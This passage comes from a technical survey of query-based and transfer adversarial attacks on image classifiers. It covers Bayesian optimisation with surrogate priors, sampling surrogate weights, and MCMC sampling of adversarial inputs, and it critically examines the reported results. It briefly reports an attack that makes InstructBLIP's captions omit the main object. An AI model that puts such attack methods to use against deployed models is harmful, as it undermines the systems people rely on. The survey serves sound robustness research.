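They also ran it on ImageNet at full resolution, where it worked better than Shukla and colleagues' warning would suggest. Against Inception-v3, it succeeded on 89.2% of images with an average of 169 queries. A smaller search space raised the success rate to 94.1% and cut the average to 104 queries, so reducing the dimension helps, but the attack can work without it. Cheng and colleagues initialise the length scale at √d, where d is the number of dimensions, so that the typical scaled distance r between random points does not grow with d.

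### When the victim returns only a label

*Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) uses the same loop when the victim model returns only its top label. The objective is −1 while the label is correct and 0 once it is wrong, and the attack ends at the first success. Every earlier observation is therefore −1, which gives the GP no evidence that one perturbation is better than another. The GP's variance still falls around each queried point, so the acquisition function selects points away from earlier queries. In practice, this spreads the queries evenly through a small space.

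Bayesian optimisation outperformed ray search methods such as Sign-OPT when few queries were allowed. With L∞ perturbations limited to 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries, it succeeded on 67.5% of images against ResNet50, compared with 10.3% for Sign-OPT. On CIFAR-10, Sign-OPT needed about five times as many queries to reach the same success rate.

The choice of subspace explains much of the Bayesian attack's success. For L2 attacks, Shukla and colleagues built perturbations from low-frequency waves instead of blocks. With an L2 budget of 20 against ResNet50, the Bayesian attack had a success rate of 66.7%, compared with 43.5% for Sign-OPT. Using low-frequency waves in Sign-OPT raised its rate to 56.0%, closing about half the gap. Replacing the waves with random vectors cut the Bayesian attack's rate to 33.3%. These comparisons do not include random draws from the same wave subspace, which would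 show how much the GP itself contributes.

### The surrogate's loss as a prior mean

The attacks so far in this section start from a constant prior mean, which gives no information about which perturbations are likely to work. An attacker with a surrogate model can do better, because they can compute the surrogate's loss s(δ) at any δ without querying the target model. Cheng and colleagues use this loss as the prior mean in their prior-guided Bayesian optimisation (P-BO). P-RGF, by contrast, uses only the surrogate's gradient at the current image.

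The posterior mean becomes

μ(δ) = s(δ) + **k**ᵀ**K**⁻¹(**y** − **s**)

where **s** holds the surrogate's losses at the queried points. The GP now models the difference between the victim and the surrogate. In the earlier example, suppose the surrogate's loss is 0.5 at the queried point and 0.9 at the point with r = 1. The victim's loss of 0.2 is 0.3 lower than predicted, so the mean at r = 1 falls from 0.9 to 0.9 − 0.607 × 0.3 = 0.718. The variance is still 0.632, because it depends on where the queries were and not on what they returned. P-BO therefore has the same uncertainty with a good surrogate as with a bad one, unless the attacker changes the kernel.

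Cheng and colleagues prove a bound on the regret, which is the gap between the highest possible loss and the loss at each query. Summed over T queries, with the upper confidence bound as the acquisition function, it satisfies

R_T ≤ ‖f − s‖ₖ · √(8Tγ_T / log(1 + τ⁻²))

The norm ‖·‖ₖ measures how large and how rough a function is relative to the kernel. γ_T is the most information that T queries could provide, and τ² is a noise variance that the proof adds to the model. With a prior mean of zero, ‖f‖ₖ replaces ‖f − s‖ₖ, so the surrogate improves the bound only if it is closer to the victim's loss than the zero function is. The theorem also sets β to ‖f − s‖ₖ, which an attacker does not know. Cheng and colleagues set β to 3 in their experiments.

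The requirement that the surrogate's loss be closer to the target's loss than zero is becomes strict in high dimensions. Suppose both losses are linear, with weight vectors of length one. The squared distance between the vectors is 2 − 2α, where α is their cosine, and the target's squared distance from zero is 1, so the surrogate helps only if α is above 0.5. For random vectors in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the root-mean-square cosine is 0.018. Gradient attacks can benefit from a cosine of 0.1 because they measure the slope along the surrogate's direction before relying on it. Using the surrogate as the prior mean at full weight assumes that its slope is correct, which makes the bound 34% worse when α = 0.1.

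Cheng and colleagues therefore use λs(δ) as the prior mean. The prior is closest to f in the norm ‖·‖ₖ when λ equals λ\* = ⟨f, s⟩ₖ/‖s‖ₖ², where ⟨·, ·⟩ₖ is the corresponding inner product. At that value, the surrogate cannot make the bound worse. In the linear example, λ\* equals α and the bound is multiplied by √(1 − α²). When α is 0.1, this reduces the bound by only 0.5%, so λ mainly prevents harm when the surrogate is poor.

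The attacker cannot calculate λ\* without knowing f, so P-BO picks the λ that makes the observed losses most probable. For a fixed kernel, this has a closed form:

λ = **s**ᵀ**K**⁻¹**y** / **s**ᵀ**K**⁻¹**s**

In the worked example this gives 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the predicted loss at r = 1 drops from 0.718 to 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. One observation is weak evidence for such a large correction. P-BO begins with ten random queries, standardises the losses and fits λ together with the kernel's parameters. It then treats λ as known, so the posterior variance leaves out uncertainty about how good the surrogate is.

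### What the surrogate adds

The table gives success rates within 1,000 queries, with the average number of queries over successful attacks in brackets. The first three victim models are ordinary classifiers. The fourth, also on CIFAR-10, had adversarial training, as did its surrogate. InstructBLIP writes captions for images, and the attacker wants the caption to leave out the main object.

| Victim | No surrogate | Surrogate, λ = 1 | Surrogate, fitted λ |
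|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 99.6% (83) | 99.9% (16) | 100% (15) |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 89.2% (169) | 60.8% (186) | 91.4% (115) |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 77.5% (219) | 43.9% (223) | 83.6% (189) |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 26.1% (232) | 36.2% (35) | 36.2% (27) |
| InstructBLIP, reduced search space | 68.3% (96) | 95.8% (16) | 95.8% (13) |

The results agree with the theory. On CIFAR-10, the fitted λ was about 0.8 at the fifth iteration, and fixing it at 1 did little harm. On ImageNet it was about 0.4, and fixing it at 1 was much worse than using no surrogate. The ImageNet surrogate was ResNet-152, a convolutional network, and λ was lowest when the target was ViT-B/16, a transformer.

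On CIFAR-10, P-BO needed a median of 11 queries against each of the three ordinary victim models. Ten of those queries are random, so at least half of the successful attacks needed at most one query chosen using the GP. λ starts at 1, so that query is close to a transfer attack with a correction based on ten losses. For these images, P-BO's advantage comes mainly from the surrogate.

In an ablation on ImageNet, Cheng and colleagues searched a reduced space using only the surrogate's loss and ignored the victim's outputs, which amounts to repeating a transfer attack until it succeeds. This worked on 39.8% of images against Inception-v3, with a median of two queries, while the full method reached 94.4%. Bayesian optimisation without a surrogate reached 94.1% in the reduced space, so adding the surrogate mainly reduced the average number of queries, from 104 to 81. Against ViT-B/16, the surrogate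 raised success from 86.7% to 88.2%.

A cruder way to use a surrogate is to guess from it where the best perturbation lies. Cheng and colleagues tested this with π-BO, a general method that adds a prior over the location of the optimum. They ran PGD on the surrogate and centred a Gaussian on the end point. Against ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, this took 78 queries on average, compared with 15 for P-BO and 83 without a surrogate. The median was only 12 queries, so the suggested location usually worked but gave little help when it was wrong. P-BO's prior covers the whole function, so it can still guide the search after the first guess fails.

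The number of queries also depends on how the surrogate was trained. An adversarially trained surrogate reduced the average against the same victim only from 83 queries to 66, because its loss differs so much from an ordinary network's.

### Gradients from a Gaussian process

The derivative of a GP is also Gaussian, so losses alone give a posterior over the gradient at any point. *GRAPE* (Suwandi and Yin, 2026) uses this for local search and tests it on adversarial attacks. It focuses on high-dimensional optimisation, and its baselines are general-purpose optimisers without surrogates or small grids.

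GRAPE alternates between two stages. It first makes five queries near the current point, each where it most reduces the total variance of the gradient. This reduction depends only on the query's location, so the attacker can calculate it exactly beforehand. GRAPE then takes up to 30 steps, updating the posterior after each one. The posterior gives a mean slope and a standard deviation for every direction, and GRAPE moves in the direction with the largest expected decrease in loss, conditional on the loss decreasing.

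An earlier method, MPD, picks the direction most likely to lower the loss. Suppose one direction has a mean slope of −2 with standard deviation 1, and another has a mean slope of −0.2 with standard deviation 0.1. Both go downhill with probability 0.977, so MPD ranks them equally. GRAPE prefers the first, scoring them about 2.1 and 0.21. However, GRAPE's score leaves out the chance that a direction goes uphill. A direction with mean slope 0 and standard deviation 3 scores 2.4, higher than either, although it is as likely to go up as down. Suwandi and Yin regard this preference for uncertain directions as exploration.

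On MNIST, GRAPE needed 216 queries on average, MPD 827 and standard Bayesian optimisation 1,589. On CIFAR-10, GRAPE needed 341 and the standard method 2,563. The perturbation budgets were loose, at 0.3 for MNIST and 0.2 for CIFAR-10, where the usual budget is 8/255, less than a sixth as large. Suwandi and Yin also give the dimension of CIFAR-10 images as 1,024, although a 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values.

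GRAPE leads partly because its default step is ten times as long as MPD's, relative to the size of the search space. With MPD's step length, GRAPE took 392 queries on MNIST, and its advantage over MPD fell from a factor of 3.8 to 2.1.

### Computing time

Computing the posterior exactly requires solving a system with one equation per query, which takes time that grows with the cube of the number of queries. Going from 200 to 1,000 queries makes each calculation take 125 times as long. The attacker must also maximise the acquisition function before every query. P-BO does this with 50 gradient steps, each of which needs the surrogate's gradient. It averages 115 queries against Inception-v3 and so needs 5,250 surrogate gradients per image for each starting point.

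Suwandi and Yin timed whole attacks on MNIST on a desktop computer with one graphics card:

| Method | Average queries | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 1,971 | 51 seconds |
| Standard Bayesian optimisation | 1,589 | 1,810 seconds |
| MPD | 827 | 251 seconds |
| GRAPE | 216 | 94 seconds |

Compared with random search, standard Bayesian optimisation takes about 4.6 seconds of extra computing time for every query it saves, and GRAPE takes about 0.025 seconds. An attacker with unlimited free access to the victim would do better with random search here. GRAPE is preferable if queries cost money, are limited in number or take a long time to answer. These ratios are rough because the figure for random search is doubtful. Suwandi and Yin report a standard deviation of 498 queries over ten runs, but it could be at most about 92, given their average of 1,971 queries and their limit of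 2,000 per attack.

### Mapping the whole adversarial region

Stopping an attack at its first success gives little information about how many other inputs would also work. Gibson and colleagues use a GP to estimate the whole set of inputs whose attack score exceeds a threshold. Their method, ATLAS, makes some of its queries in local regions where the predicted score is close to the threshold, to locate the boundary of the set. It makes the rest in local regions where the posterior probability of success, Φ(μ/σ), is high, to collect varied examples from the interior. Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and μ and σ are the posterior mean and standard deviation of the score relative to the threshold.

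The method depends on the GP being accurate far from the data, so ATLAS sets aside some random queries, fits a second model to the GP's errors on them and subtracts the predicted error. Gibson and colleagues tested this on artificial functions in 100 dimensions, where the target set filled 5% of the space and the budget was 650 queries. On one of them, the Ackley function, the uncorrected model identified 9.2% of the target set. Using 50 of the queries for correction raised this to 22.8%, but the share of positive predictions that were correct fell from 77.1% to 60.3%. On the Rastrigin function, correction raised the share of the target set identified from 0.2% to 20.3%.

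Gibson and colleagues also report that ATLAS finds more representative sets of attacks than BayesOpt and two other query attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. But on both artificial functions, which have far fewer dimensions than an image, the corrected model still missed more than three quarters of a set whose extent was known. A developer who audits a classifier this way could not take a lack of predicted attacks in a region as evidence that it is safe.

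## Why attack a posterior over models instead of one model?

The surrogates in the last two sections only guided the attacker's queries. A pure transfer attack gets no feedback from the victim, so a perturbation that exploits the quirks of one surrogate may fail. An attacker with a posterior over the victim's weights can instead look for a perturbation that works on many plausible victims.

### The victim as a draw from a posterior

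Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020) argue explicitly for this approach in *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*. They assume the attacker knows the victim's architecture, training data and weight-decay setting, but not its weights. Two training runs with identical settings end at different weights because each starts from random weights and processes the images in random batches. Gubri and colleagues argue that these final weights roughly follow the posterior p(w | D), based on earlier experiments in which the chance that training finds a particular function correlated strongly with that function's posterior probability. They concede that this link is an observed pattern that hasn't been definitively proven.

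If the argument holds, the best perturbation is the one that minimises the probability of the correct label, averaged over the posterior:

δ\* = arg min E[p(y | x + δ, w)], with w ~ p(w | D), over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Nobody can compute this average exactly for a network with millions of weights. The Monte Carlo version draws M weight settings and averages over those. In practice, attackers also replace the probability with the loss:

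δ = arg max (1/M) · Σᵢ L(x + δ, y, wᵢ), with wᵢ ~ p(w | D)

*Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) equates minimising the average probability of the correct label with maximising the average cross-entropy, but the two objectives can favour different perturbations. Suppose there are two labels and two sampled networks. One perturbation lowers the probability of the correct label to 0.1 on both networks, so it fools both. Another lowers it to 0.6 on one network and 0.001 on the other, so it fools only one. The average probability is 0.1 for the first perturbation and 0.30 for the second, so minimising it correctly favours the first. The average cross-entropy is 2.30 for the first and 3.71 for the second, so maximising it favours the second. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a single badly fooled network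 can dominate the average.

An ordinary transfer attack uses one model (M = 1). Training that model with weight decay gives a MAP estimate of its weights, so the attacker replaces the whole posterior with one of its peaks.

An attacker can get more draws by training more networks from scratch. Under Gubri and colleagues' assumptions, each network is an exact draw from the distribution of victim models, and they accept that an ensemble of these networks is optimal for an attacker with unlimited computing power. Bayesian sampling produces approximate draws with less computation.

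### Two ways to sample weights

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) applies Langevin dynamics to the weights during training:

w ← w − η · ∇U(w) + √(2η) · ξ

Here U(w) is −log p(D | w) − log p(w), η is the learning rate and ξ is a vector of standard Gaussian noise. The sampler estimates ∇U from a random batch of training images. With small steps and enough time, the weights it visits follow the posterior. But the posterior of a neural network has many separate peaks, or modes, and a sampler with small steps rarely moves from one to another.

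Gubri and colleagues chose cyclical SGLD (cSGLD), which brings the learning rate back up at regular intervals. Each cycle begins with large steps that move the weights towards a new mode. The learning rate then falls, and the sampler saves a few networks near that mode. On ImageNet, each cycle lasted 45 epochs (passes through the training data) and produced three networks.

SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) fits a Gaussian to the weights visited during a single training run. Its mean is the average of those weights, and its covariance combines each weight's variance over the run with a low-rank matrix that captures the main correlations between weights. The attacker can draw any number of networks from this Gaussian, whereas cSGLD returns a fixed set. However, all of SWAG's draws lie around one average.

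Gubri and colleagues' attack cycles through the saved networks and computes the gradient of only one at each step. It therefore needs no more gradients than an attack on a single network, and all of the extra computation is in training.

### What several modes add

Replacing a single ResNet-50 surrogate with ResNet-50 samples from cSGLD raised the success rate of iterated FGSM against a separately trained ResNet-50 from 47.8% to 78.7%. Against EfficientNet-B0, which has a different architecture, success rose from 12.8% to 31.1%. Training took 135 epochs in each case, and the L∞ budget was 4/255. In another test, Gubri and colleagues ran cSGLD for 225 epochs and found that about 4.3 independently trained networks were needed to transfer equally well, which took 2.5 times as much computation.

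When the victim's architecture was unknown and the attacker had enough compute, attacking independently trained networks worked better than attacking cSGLD samples. On CIFAR-10, Gubri and colleagues attacked four architectures together and tested the adversarial examples on a fifth. Under L∞, using four independently trained networks per architecture gave a higher success rate than cSGLD on all five victims, with the largest gap on VGG19 (59.1% compared with 45.2%). Those ensembles took four times as much training as cSGLD. With equal training, cSGLD had the higher success rate on four of the five victims.

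This fits a distinction that Gubri and colleagues draw. Bayesian averaging assumes that the true model is in the set under consideration and shifts weight towards it. An ensemble doesn't assume this and can work better when the true model is outside the set. A posterior over the weights of other architectures does not include a VGG19 victim. Gubri and colleagues extend the theory with a prior over architectures, but in these tests they left the victim's architecture out of the surrogates.

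Some of cSGLD's largest gains also have little to do with uncertainty. In L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, adversarial examples made with cSGLD transferred better in most of the tests than those made with 15 independent networks. Gubri and colleagues suggest that the ordinary networks' gradients had often vanished, leaving the attack no direction to follow.

The value of sampling several modes depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, new modes and extra samples near an existing mode both helped. Attack success against the same architecture rose from 76.6% to 81.6% between cSGLD's first and second cycles, then to 87.2% as the second cycle added more samples around its mode. With enough training, fast geometric ensembling, which stays around a single optimum, did better than cSGLD. On ImageNet, the gains came mainly from visiting new modes, and fast geometric ensembling did not match cSGLD. Gubri and colleagues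 suspect that modes are less well connected on larger datasets.

### LGV and flat minima

*LGV* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that takes less compute and does not try to sample a posterior accurately. LGV (large geometric vicinity) starts from a trained network and continues training for five to ten epochs at a high constant learning rate. For ResNet-50, that rate was half the one used at the start of normal training, which is enough to push the weights out of the minimum where they had settled. LGV saves the weights four times per epoch, and the attack cycles through the saved networks.

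Gubri and colleagues tested LGV on 2,000 ImageNet images and eight victims. They included several simpler surrogates that separate the possible causes of its success:

| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-201 | Inception-v3 | Mean of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained network | 45.3% | 17.5% | 5.3% | 23.1% |
| The same network with random weight noise | 60.6% | 22.9% | 6.6% | 31.4% |
| Average of the LGV weights | 84.9% | 44.2% | 12.2% | 50.3% |
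| Average of the LGV weights with random noise | 90.2% | 49.9% | 13.5% | 55.8% |
| LGV's saved networks | 95.4% | 69.3% | 25.3% | 70.9% |

The average of the LGV weights is a single network, so attacking it involves no uncertainty about weights. This attack still achieves 27 of the 48 percentage points that LGV gains over the original network. Most of the improvement therefore comes from using a better surrogate, and the rest comes from using several surrogates.

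It also matters which networks the attack uses. Adding random noise to the average weights gains 5.5 points, while using LGV's saved networks gains 20.6. Training moves the weights much further in some directions than in others, and those directions evidently produce more useful variation than random ones.

Gubri and colleagues attribute the surrogate's improvement to its flatness. A minimum is flat if the training loss stays low when the weights change a little. They found that LGV's weights lie in flatter regions and produce adversarial examples at flatter maxima of the attack loss. They conjecture that the victim's loss surface is a slightly shifted copy of the surrogate's, so a perturbation at a flat maximum is more likely to keep the victim's loss high.

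For example, suppose one perturbation reaches a loss of 3 on the surrogate, at a maximum with curvature 8, and another reaches 2.5, at a maximum with curvature 1. If the victim's loss surface is the same but shifted by 0.5, the losses there are about 3 − ½ × 8 × 0.5² = 2.0 and 2.5 − ½ × 1 × 0.5² = 2.4, so the second perturbation works better on the victim despite its lower loss on the surrogate. As Gubri and colleagues acknowledge, treating the victim's surface as a shifted copy is most plausible when the two architectures are similar.

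### Fine-tuning the surrogate towards the worst case

The attack in "Making Substitute Models More Bayesian" starts with a simple distribution over weights, an isotropic Gaussian N(ŵ, σ²I). Sampling from it adds independent noise with the same variance to every weight of a network ŵ. Li and colleagues reason that the attacker should explore all directions equally because they don't know how victim models are distributed.

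They then fine-tune ŵ so that networks drawn from the Gaussian also classify well. Minimising the average loss over many draws would be expensive. They therefore minimise the loss at the worst point in a region around ŵ, and use a straight-line approximation to find it. The worst change to the weights is a step of length λ along the gradient:

Δw\* = λ · ∇L / ‖∇L‖

Substituting this step into the approximation gives the objective L + λ‖∇L‖, where L is the average training loss and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the weights. The fine-tuning therefore penalises large gradients, which pushes ŵ towards flat regions of the loss. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a general training method for finding flat minima, uses the same worst-case step.

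After fine-tuning, Li and colleagues replace the isotropic Gaussian over the weights with the one SWAG fits, plus a little isotropic noise. They tested each stage on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 surrogate and a perturbation budget of 4/255. The average success rate over six victim models rose from 43.1% for iterated FGSM on the original network to 57.4% with isotropic noise on the weights, then to 79.0% with fine-tuning, the largest gain, and to 83.4% with SWAG as well.

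SWAG's contribution is hard to isolate because Li and colleagues fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.05 with SWAG and 0.001 without it. LGV's results suggest that a high learning rate is useful on its own. SWAG also centres the distribution on the average of the weights, which improved transfer in LGV even with a single network. The correlations between weights that SWAG can capture seem to matter little, since Li and colleagues found almost no difference when they kept only each weight's variance.

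On seven ImageNet victims, the full Bayesian attack with a single ResNet-50 architecture averaged 92.2%, compared with 46.6% for a plain ensemble of four architectures and 57.5% for an ensemble attack that reduces the variance of the gradients. This test does not show that a posterior beats an ensemble in general, because the networks in the ensembles did not have the same fine-tuning as the ResNet-50.

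### Adding noise to the input

*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* extends the method by adding noise to the input as well as the weights. With S noise vectors eₖ, the attack maximises

(1/MS) · Σⱼ Σₖ L(x + δ + eₖ, y, wⱼ)

The noise is either an isotropic Gaussian or a distribution learned from the perturbations that the attack has already tried. Li and colleagues also apply a worst-case change to the input during fine-tuning. By the same algebra as before, this adds a penalty λₑ‖∇ₓL‖, averaged over the training images, which makes the surrogate less sensitive to small input changes.

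The tests used 5,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50 surrogate, an L∞ budget of 8/255 and 50 attack steps. The ten victim models are five convolutional networks, four transformers and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention. All results in this table come from that 2023 paper. The table also includes DI²-FGSM, which randomly resizes and pads the input at each step and uses no distribution over weights.

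| Attack | Fine-tunes the surrogate | Gradients per image | Success on ViT-B | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM | No | 50 | 6.5% | 20.47% |
| DI²-FGSM | No | 50 | 17.6% | 44.47% |
| LGV | Yes | 250 | 14.2% | 45.20% |
| Basic Bayesian attack | Yes | 250 | 24.0% | 56.06% |
| Basic Bayesian attack with DI² | Yes | 250 | 46.9% | 70.19% |
| Extended attack | No | 1,250 | 29.2% | 56.39% |
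| Extended attack | Yes | 1,250 | 58.2% | 75.20% |

Success depends heavily on the victim models. In the earlier paper, where all ten victims were convolutional, the basic Bayesian attack averaged 91.33% and LGV 72.28%, at the same budget and with the same surrogate architecture. On the newer set, LGV is barely ahead of random resizing overall and does worse on all four transformers. Sampling the weights of a ResNet-50 seems to help most when the victim resembles a ResNet-50.

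The extension also improves on the basic attack mostly against victims unlike the surrogate. The success rate on BEiT-B, a transformer, rose from 33.6% to 74.0%. On ResNet-152 it rose only from 96.2% to 99.1%, because there was little room to improve.

### The cost in gradients

The extended attack samples five weight settings and five input noises at each step and computes a gradient for every combination. Over 50 steps, this takes 5 × 5 × 50 = 1,250 gradients, compared with 50 for iterated FGSM. Running iterated FGSM for longer would probably not make its examples transfer as well, since Gubri and colleagues found that transfer levels off by about 50 steps. A fairer baseline would be a method such as DI² with 25 random transformations at every step.

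The basic attack with DI² achieves 70.19% using 250 gradients. The extended attack without DI² scores only five points higher, using five times as many gradients. Adding DI² to the extended attack raises its average to 78.73%.

Fine-tuning also takes computation. Li and colleagues fine-tune for ten epochs, and the two worst-case terms need about two extra gradients per training image in each epoch. With ImageNet's 1.28 million images, the total is roughly 38 million gradients, as many as the attack itself uses on 31,000 images. An attacker can fine-tune once and reuse the surrogate, but fine-tuning accounts for most of the computation when there are only a few images to attack.

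### Adversarially trained victims

Against five victims with adversarial training, the fine-tuned extension had an average success rate of only 13.33%, compared with 11.12% for the basic attack. Even these figures may be too high, because some of the images counted as successes could be ones that those networks would have misclassified without an attack. Li and colleagues chose test images that the surrogate and the ten ordinary victims classified correctly, but they describe no such check for the adversarially trained ones.

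A stronger input penalty makes the surrogate more like a robust network, which helps against robust victims. With the weight penalty at zero, raising the input penalty λₑ from 1 to 10 increased attack success on robust victims from 14.1% to 22.7%, but cut it on ordinary victims from 74.3% to 47.4%. An attacker therefore has to guess how the victim was trained before choosing λₑ, and the Bayesian formulation gives no prior for that guess.

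The extended attack succeeded 85.04% of the time against randomised smoothing, compared with 26.76% for the basic attack. Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of the input, each with Gaussian noise added, and takes a majority vote. The extension probably did better because it also averages over noisy copies of the input, so it optimises something close to what the defence computes.

### Does the gain come from Bayesian inference?

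A posterior should get its spread from the data, but the isotropic Gaussian does not. Li and colleagues tuned σ on CIFAR-10 by measuring how well attacks transferred at several values, and 0.012 worked best for the network without fine-tuning. An attacker who cannot query the victim would have to tune σ on other networks and hope that the same value suits the victim.

The worst-case fine-tuning is also only loosely connected to the distribution it is supposed to represent. Li and colleagues describe the region around ŵ as a confidence region of the Gaussian, but on ImageNet they set its radius λ to 1. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so a draw with standard deviation σ typically lies about 5,000σ from the centre. After fine-tuning, they use σ values of 0.002 and 0.009, which put a typical draw at a distance of about 10 or 45, so practically none of the Gaussian's probability mass lies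 within the region that the fine-tuning covers.

The extension's own ablation is the strongest evidence that something else drives most of the gain. These are the average success rates on the ten ordinary victims, with and without each worst-case term in the fine-tuning:

| | No input term (λₑ = 0) | Input term (λₑ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No weight term (λ = 0) | 47.66% | 74.33% |
| Weight term (λ = 1) | 55.58% | 75.20% |

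The input term adds about 20 to 27 points, while the weight term adds 7.9 by itself but only 0.9 once the input term is present. Li and colleagues note that training on worst-case inputs resembles adversarial training, and a mildly robust surrogate may rely less on the fragile features that other networks do not share. All four attacks sample weights and inputs, so the table does not measure how much sampling itself helps.

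Results without fine-tuning support the same conclusion. Isotropic noise on the weights alone raised the average from 20.5% to about 28.0%. Adding isotropic noise to the input raised it to 45.1%, and learning the shape of the input noise raised it to 56.4%. Most of this improvement comes from varying the input, which does not represent uncertainty about the victim's weights. However, Li and colleagues justify varying the input partly by noting that victims preprocess images differently.

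Flatness and averaging over weights are not entirely separate explanations. For small isotropic noise, the average training loss is approximately

E[L(w + σξ)] ≈ L(w) + (σ²/2) · tr(H)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives and its trace, tr(H), is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. A network that performs well on average over a Gaussian must therefore lie in a fairly flat region. But an attacker can look for flatness directly, with no prior or posterior, so the success of flat surrogates is not evidence for the Bayesian account in particular.

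### A bound on transfer

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, analyse transfer with a PAC-Bayesian bound. Such bounds usually limit how much worse a trained model does on new data than on its training data. In this version, the adversarial example takes the place of the trained model, and the surrogates take the place of the training data. With high probability over the choice of K surrogates,

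R_T(x′) ≤ max R_S(x′ + e) + D/c₁ + c₂r + κ, over all e with ‖e‖₂ ≤ ρ

R_T is the expected failure of the adversarial example on victims, and R_S is its average failure on the surrogates. D measures how differently victims and surrogates respond to inputs that already fool the surrogates. The number r is an upper limit on the expected failure over the surrogate distribution. c₁ and c₂ are constants, and κ shrinks as K grows.

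The maximum is low only if x′ fools the surrogates and keeps fooling them after a small shift, so the bound supports looking for flatness around the adversarial example. It has no term for flatness in the surrogate's weights, which LGV and the weight term in Li and colleagues' fine-tuning aim for. Zheng and colleagues instead classify LGV and the Bayesian attack as ways to reduce the difference between surrogates and victims, because both produce many variants of one network. This agrees with Li and colleagues' original motivation. However, nobody can calculate D without access to the victims, so the bound cannot be used to determine how much of the gain comes from each source.

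Zheng and colleagues' attack, DRAP, combines both ideas. It fine-tunes five architectures, two of them with adversarial training, and saves 40 networks from each. At each step it attacks one of these 200 networks, and after an early phase it looks for a perturbation that still works under the worst small shift. They report significant improvements over 23 earlier attacks, including the Bayesian one. But they generally ran the earlier attacks on the five original networks, so DRAP had many more surrogates as well as a different method.

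### Sampling only a small part of the network

An attacker can freeze the surrogate, add a small head of a few extra layers, and sample only the head's weights, which avoids fine-tuning the whole surrogate. TASAR uses this post-train strategy against systems that recognise human actions from skeleton movements, and a frequency-based attack uses it against detectors of AI-generated images.

The strategy makes averaging over models much cheaper. Let h(x) be the output of the frozen network and J the matrix of its derivatives with respect to x. If gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to h for the i-th sampled head, the averaged gradient with respect to the input is

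(1/M) · Σᵢ Jᵀgᵢ = Jᵀ · (1/M) · Σᵢ gᵢ

The attacker can average the gradients of the small heads and then pass the result back through the large network once, so using a hundred sampled heads takes little more compute than using one.

The main limitation, also visible in this equation, is that every sampled model shares J. If h has 2,048 entries, all of the input gradients lie in a space of at most 2,048 dimensions, out of 150,528 for a standard ImageNet image. Sampling the head changes how the attack weights the surrogate's features, but it cannot represent a victim that has learned different features.

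## Can adversarial inputs be sampled rather than optimised?

An attacker can also treat the adversarial input itself as the unknown and draw it at random, with high-loss inputs more likely to come up. For an original image x with label y, the usual density is

p(x′) ∝ exp(L(x′, y) / τ), for ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε,

and zero outside the ε-ball. This is the posterior that Ding and colleagues use, with τ = 1/γ. The temperature τ sets how strongly the density favours a high loss.

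### From the strongest attack to random noise

As τ approaches zero, a draw becomes as strong as a perfect PGD attack. When τ is very large, the loss has little effect, so a draw is almost uniform noise. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) defines average-case robustness as the probability that a classifier's prediction stays the same under random noise. High-temperature draws fail to change the prediction at about that rate, but an optimiser can succeed whenever the probability is below one, if it finds the right point.

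A linear loss shows how low the temperature has to be. Suppose an image has 3,072 values, as in CIFAR-10, the gradient has the same size in every coordinate, and the best L∞ perturbation raises the loss by 10. FGSM finds that perturbation exactly. Under the density above, the coordinates are independent and the average increase in loss is

10 × (coth a − 1/a), with a = 10/(3,072τ)

| Temperature τ | Average increase in loss |
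|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 1.08 |
| 0.001 | 6.96 |
| 0.0001 | 9.69 |

At τ = 1 a draw is hardly better than noise, because the ball contains far more ordinary perturbations than strong ones. Real networks are not linear, but a related limit applies to any loss. If a region fills a share v of the ball and the loss varies by at most R within the ball, the region's probability at τ = 1 is at most v · exp(R). With R = 10, inputs that fill a billionth of the ball are drawn at most about 0.002% of the time. When adversarial inputs are that rare, the attacker needs a very low temperature, and the samples then gather around the same maxima that PGD seeks.

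*Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (2021) uses a density proportional to the loss itself, which gives even less weight to strong attacks. An input with a loss of 10 is ten times as likely as one with a loss of 1, compared with about 8,100 times as likely under the exponential density at τ = 1.

Choosing τ is largely guesswork. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) describes the same difficulty with two training objectives, each of which has a parameter that moves it between the average and the worst case. Neither parameter is clearly related to the resulting robustness.

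### Random walks that settle into the density

Nobody can compute the normalising constant of this density, which is an integral over the whole ball. MCMC methods avoid it by comparing two points at a time. The basic method, Metropolis–Hastings, works as follows:

1. Start at some input x, such as the original image.
2. Propose a new input x′ from a distribution q(x′ | x), for example by adding a little noise.
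3. Compute the ratio r = p(x′) q(x | x′) / (p(x) q(x′ | x)).
4. Move to x′ with probability min(1, r). Otherwise stay at x and count it again.

The normalising constant cancels in the acceptance ratio r. The two q terms correct for any tendency to propose some inputs more often than others. After enough steps, the chain visits each region in proportion to its probability. But in thousands of dimensions, random noise rarely raises the loss by much, so a chain that uses it for proposals moves very slowly.

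Langevin dynamics uses the gradient to choose better moves:

x ← x + α∇ₓL(x, y) + √(2ατ) · ξ

Here α is the step size and ξ is standard Gaussian noise. At τ = 0 the noise vanishes, leaving only gradient ascent. *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization* (2020) uses separate step sizes for the gradient and the noise, as some other versions do. An attacker who reduces the noise in these versions to get stronger examples is lowering the temperature, possibly without intending to.

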